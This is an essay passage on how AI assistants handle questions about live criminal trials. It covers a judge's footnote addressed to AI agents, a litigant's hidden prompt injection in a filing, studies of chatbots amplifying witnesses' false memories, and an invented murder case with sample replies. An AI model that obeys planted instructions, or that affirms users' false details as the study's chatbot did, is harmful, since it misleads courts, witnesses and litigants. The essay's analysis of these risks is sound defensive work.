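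Law professor Eugene Volokh, who posted the footnote in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), noted that it isn't clear whether such a note will affect any AI program. An assistant will see the footnote only if it retrieves the order or learned the text in training. The companies that make assistants were not parties to the case.

Obeying the footnote just because it is addressed to AI would also be risky. In another case, a man suing a medical group reportedly hid text in a filing telling AI systems to side with him, which the judge called "serious litigation abuse" (McKay (2026), in *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing*). Rosenstengel wrote her request openly and for a good purpose, but a campaign could forge a court order in the same style. Developers therefore do better to have assistants treat instructions in a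 retrieved document as information about what its author wants. An assistant can still give Rosenstengel's advice because it is sensible.

### Witnesses, defendants and people without a lawyer

An assistant poses a different problem for a witness than for a juror, because it could change what the witness remembers. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions in a survey, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot that used a language model. A control group answered no such questions. Some of the questions were misleading, including one that assumed the robbers had come by car when they had arrived on foot.

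People who talked to the language model formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. The model misled them on 36.4% of the relevant responses. A week later, they had no fewer false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

The researchers had told this chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, so the figures are close to the worst case. An ordinary assistant might correct the mistake about the car, but it might also agree, especially if the user supplies the false detail and a planted page supports it. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, 180 people read an article and some then discussed it with a chatbot that slipped in false details. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than a misleading written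 summary did, which suggests that conversation adds to the effect.

English courts distinguish between helping witnesses understand a trial and coaching them. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal allowed witnesses to learn how a courtroom works but ruled out rehearsing their evidence. In 2026 an English trial stopped because the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents. Stopping the trial was not a finding that the complainant had lied. *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports that Court of Appeal judges raised concerns about regulation. Human Events, a partisan American site, places the trial at Lewes Crown Court in *UK rape trial collapses after accuser admits using AI chatbot* (2026).

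An assistant can tell a witness where to sit, who will ask the questions and that they can say "I don't remember". It shouldn't suggest what happened, draft testimony or use news reports to fill gaps in the witness's memory. If the witness wants to record what they remember before it fades, the assistant can suggest writing it down in their own words, without help, and giving it to the police or a lawyer.

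Defendants also risk having what they tell an assistant used as evidence. IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) reports that chatbot conversations now appear in American court cases and warns that they lack legal privilege, the protection that keeps talks with a lawyer confidential. If a user says that police want to interview them about a fire, the assistant should suggest a lawyer before it asks what happened. This is another reason not to question users about their role, because someone may later demand a record of their answers.

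People who represent themselves often need the most help. According to advice from California's Courts of Appeal, reproduced in *Appellate AI Guidance* (2025), AI may help them by explaining legal words in plain language and helping them understand the steps in a case. So an assistant should explain a legal term to a litigant preparing an appeal even if it should not explain the same term to a juror.

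### Public material that the jury may never hear

Some accurate, public information about a defendant may never reach the jury. American and English courts limit the use of previous convictions as evidence, because jurors might convict someone for their past.

Courts sometimes make such material public by accident, as when an exhibit appeared on the broadcast of the preliminary hearing in the Robinson case in July 2026. Birle (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that the judge began the last day of the hearing by limiting which exhibits broadcasters could show. The article's headline identifies what kind of document the exhibit was, in wording that relies on many assumptions about it. An assistant that leaves the contents out of its answer could still reveal them in the title of a link.

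If someone asks what happened, an assistant can say that an exhibit appeared by mistake and that the judge then restricted the broadcast. It doesn't need to describe the exhibit. Leaving out the description avoids revealing the contents to people who only wanted to know how the hearing went, though a user determined to see the exhibit will probably find it elsewhere.

The same approach works for a ruling that excludes evidence. "The judge ruled that the jury may not hear a statement the defendant made to police, because the police had not told him of his right to a lawyer" explains the decision without repeating the statement. Readers can then judge whether the reason sounds fair. Those who want to argue that the judge was wrong may also need the statement, and the assistant can link them to the published ruling where that is lawful.

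Leaked confessions need more care than previous convictions, because they may be false as well as inadmissible. The Innocence Project found false confessions in about 29% of 375 American cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person. An anonymous report of a confession is even less reliable, since the person may never have confessed. Before trial, an assistant should mention a confession only if the user asks about one or it is central to a dispute that the court has heard in public. The assistant should then say who alleges the confession and whether the defence challenges it.

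An assistant can also mention a previous conviction when it is part of the charge. If someone is accused of possessing a gun after an earlier conviction, the case would be incomprehensible without mentioning that conviction. After the verdict, there is little reason to withhold this kind of material unless a retrial is likely or a court order still applies.

### Should the answer depend on the country?

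If a company applied the strictest rule it faces anywhere to all of its users, any government could hide a political trial from all of them by issuing a secrecy order, though the policy would be simple and would stop banned material from crossing borders. Australia has about 28 million people, so following its order on Cardinal Pell's trial everywhere would have withheld accurate reports of the verdict from more than 99% of the world to protect one Australian jury.

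Using only the rules of the user's own country also has problems. Location data can be wrong, and users can hide their location. Local law can be unsettled, as the differing Munich and Berlin rulings on AI summaries showed.

In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law didn't require Google to remove links from search results worldwide, but that Google had to remove them across the EU and seriously discourage people there from reaching them through other versions of its site. An assistant could similarly apply minimum limits everywhere and extra ones when the user is in the same country as the trial. At a minimum, it would not give an opinion on guilt before a verdict, present planted claims as fact, or identify protected complainants or children. Protection for complainants should apply everywhere because people abroad can reveal a name as easily as people in the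 country can.

An assistant that can't answer because of a local legal limit also needs to be careful how it explains this. Australian courts fined some outlets for articles that told readers about a story they couldn't report, so the assistant shouldn't say "I can't tell you about the famous man's conviction because of a court order", which reveals the conviction. "I can't help with that question" is less informative, but it may be all the assistant can lawfully say in such a case.

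### An invented case

Owen Marrick, a ferry engineer in the invented American town of Port Arden, is charged with murder and arson after a night guard died in a fire at the ferry terminal. He has pleaded not guilty. Twelve websites claim he confessed to a cellmate, and all of them lead back to one anonymous post. Accounts that apparently support Marrick claim, without evidence, that the guard's brother started the fire. Marrick has a real conviction for criminal damage from 2011, and the judge is considering whether the jury may hear about it.

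If a user asks "Did he do it?" on 5 December 2026, the assistant could answer:

> No court has decided that. Prosecutors have charged Owen Marrick with murder and arson over the fire at the Port Arden ferry terminal, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he was in the building when the fire started, but his lawyer says he had already gone home. His jury trial is due to start on 8 February 2027.

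The answer responds to the question in its first sentence and then gives the main point in dispute. It leaves out the confession and the guard's brother because the user didn't ask about either, and raising them would spread the planted claims. It omits the 2011 conviction because the jury may never hear about it. If the user replies that Marrick has confessed, the assistant should say that it found no court record or reliable report of a confession and that all the sites cite the same anonymous post.

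The reply to "What is the latest?" needs more dates:

> As of 5 December 2026, Owen Marrick is awaiting trial for murder and arson, which he denies. On 17 November the judge heard arguments about what evidence the jury may hear. I found no report of a decision. The next hearing is due on 12 January 2027. I checked the court's list of filings and local court reports, the newest of which is from 18 November.

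The assistant says "I found no report of a decision" because the court may have ruled since the last report. It mentions the dispute over evidence without revealing that the dispute concerns an old conviction. If the user asks for more, the assistant can explain the general rule on previous convictions.

In the second week of the trial, someone writes "I am on the jury, what does this term mean?" and asks about "malice". The assistant could reply:

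> I shouldn't explain that while you are on the jury. The word can mean different things in different courts, and the judge can tell you what it means in this case. You can write your question down and give it to the bailiff. If you have already looked anything up, you should tell the judge and not share it with the other jurors.

The assistant explains why it is refusing and suggests a better place for the juror to ask. The last sentence of its reply matters because one person's search in Georgia compromised the jury panel. It doesn't ask what the juror has read or how the jury is leaning.

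Changing one fact in the case, and leaving the rest as they were, can change the answer:

| Changed fact | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| The jury acquits Marrick | The first two answers open with the acquittal and leave out the prosecution's account unless the user asks for it |
| The jury convicts him | They open with the conviction, and the assistant can discuss the 2011 case and weaknesses in the evidence |
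| A witness describes the 2011 conviction to the jury | The assistant can report it as evidence from the trial and say why the judge allowed it |
| Prosecutors allege a confession in a court filing | If asked, the assistant attributes the claim to prosecutors and gives the defence's response |
| A platform shows that one network planted the confession story | If asked about the confession, the assistant also mentions the network and names the platform as the source |
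| The trial and the user are both in England | The answer on the latest news gives the charge, plea and dates, and leaves out the argument over evidence, which reporting restrictions usually cover until the trial ends |
| A judge will decide the case without a jury | The assistant still gives no opinion on guilt, but no longer needs a warning for jurors |
| Marrick escapes and police warn the public | Both answers start with the police's warning and description, because someone's safety may depend on them |
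| The person asking about "malice" is a law student | The assistant explains the term and how its meaning varies between states |

The last change is the easiest to fake. A juror who leaves out "I am on the jury" and asks only what "malice" means will get the same explanation as a student, and the assistant cannot detect the omission. Refusing to define legal terms for anyone would prevent this, but it would also deprive students, litigants and newspaper readers of ordinary help. Only the court knows who is on the jury, so the judge has to warn jurors about AI before they use an assistant.
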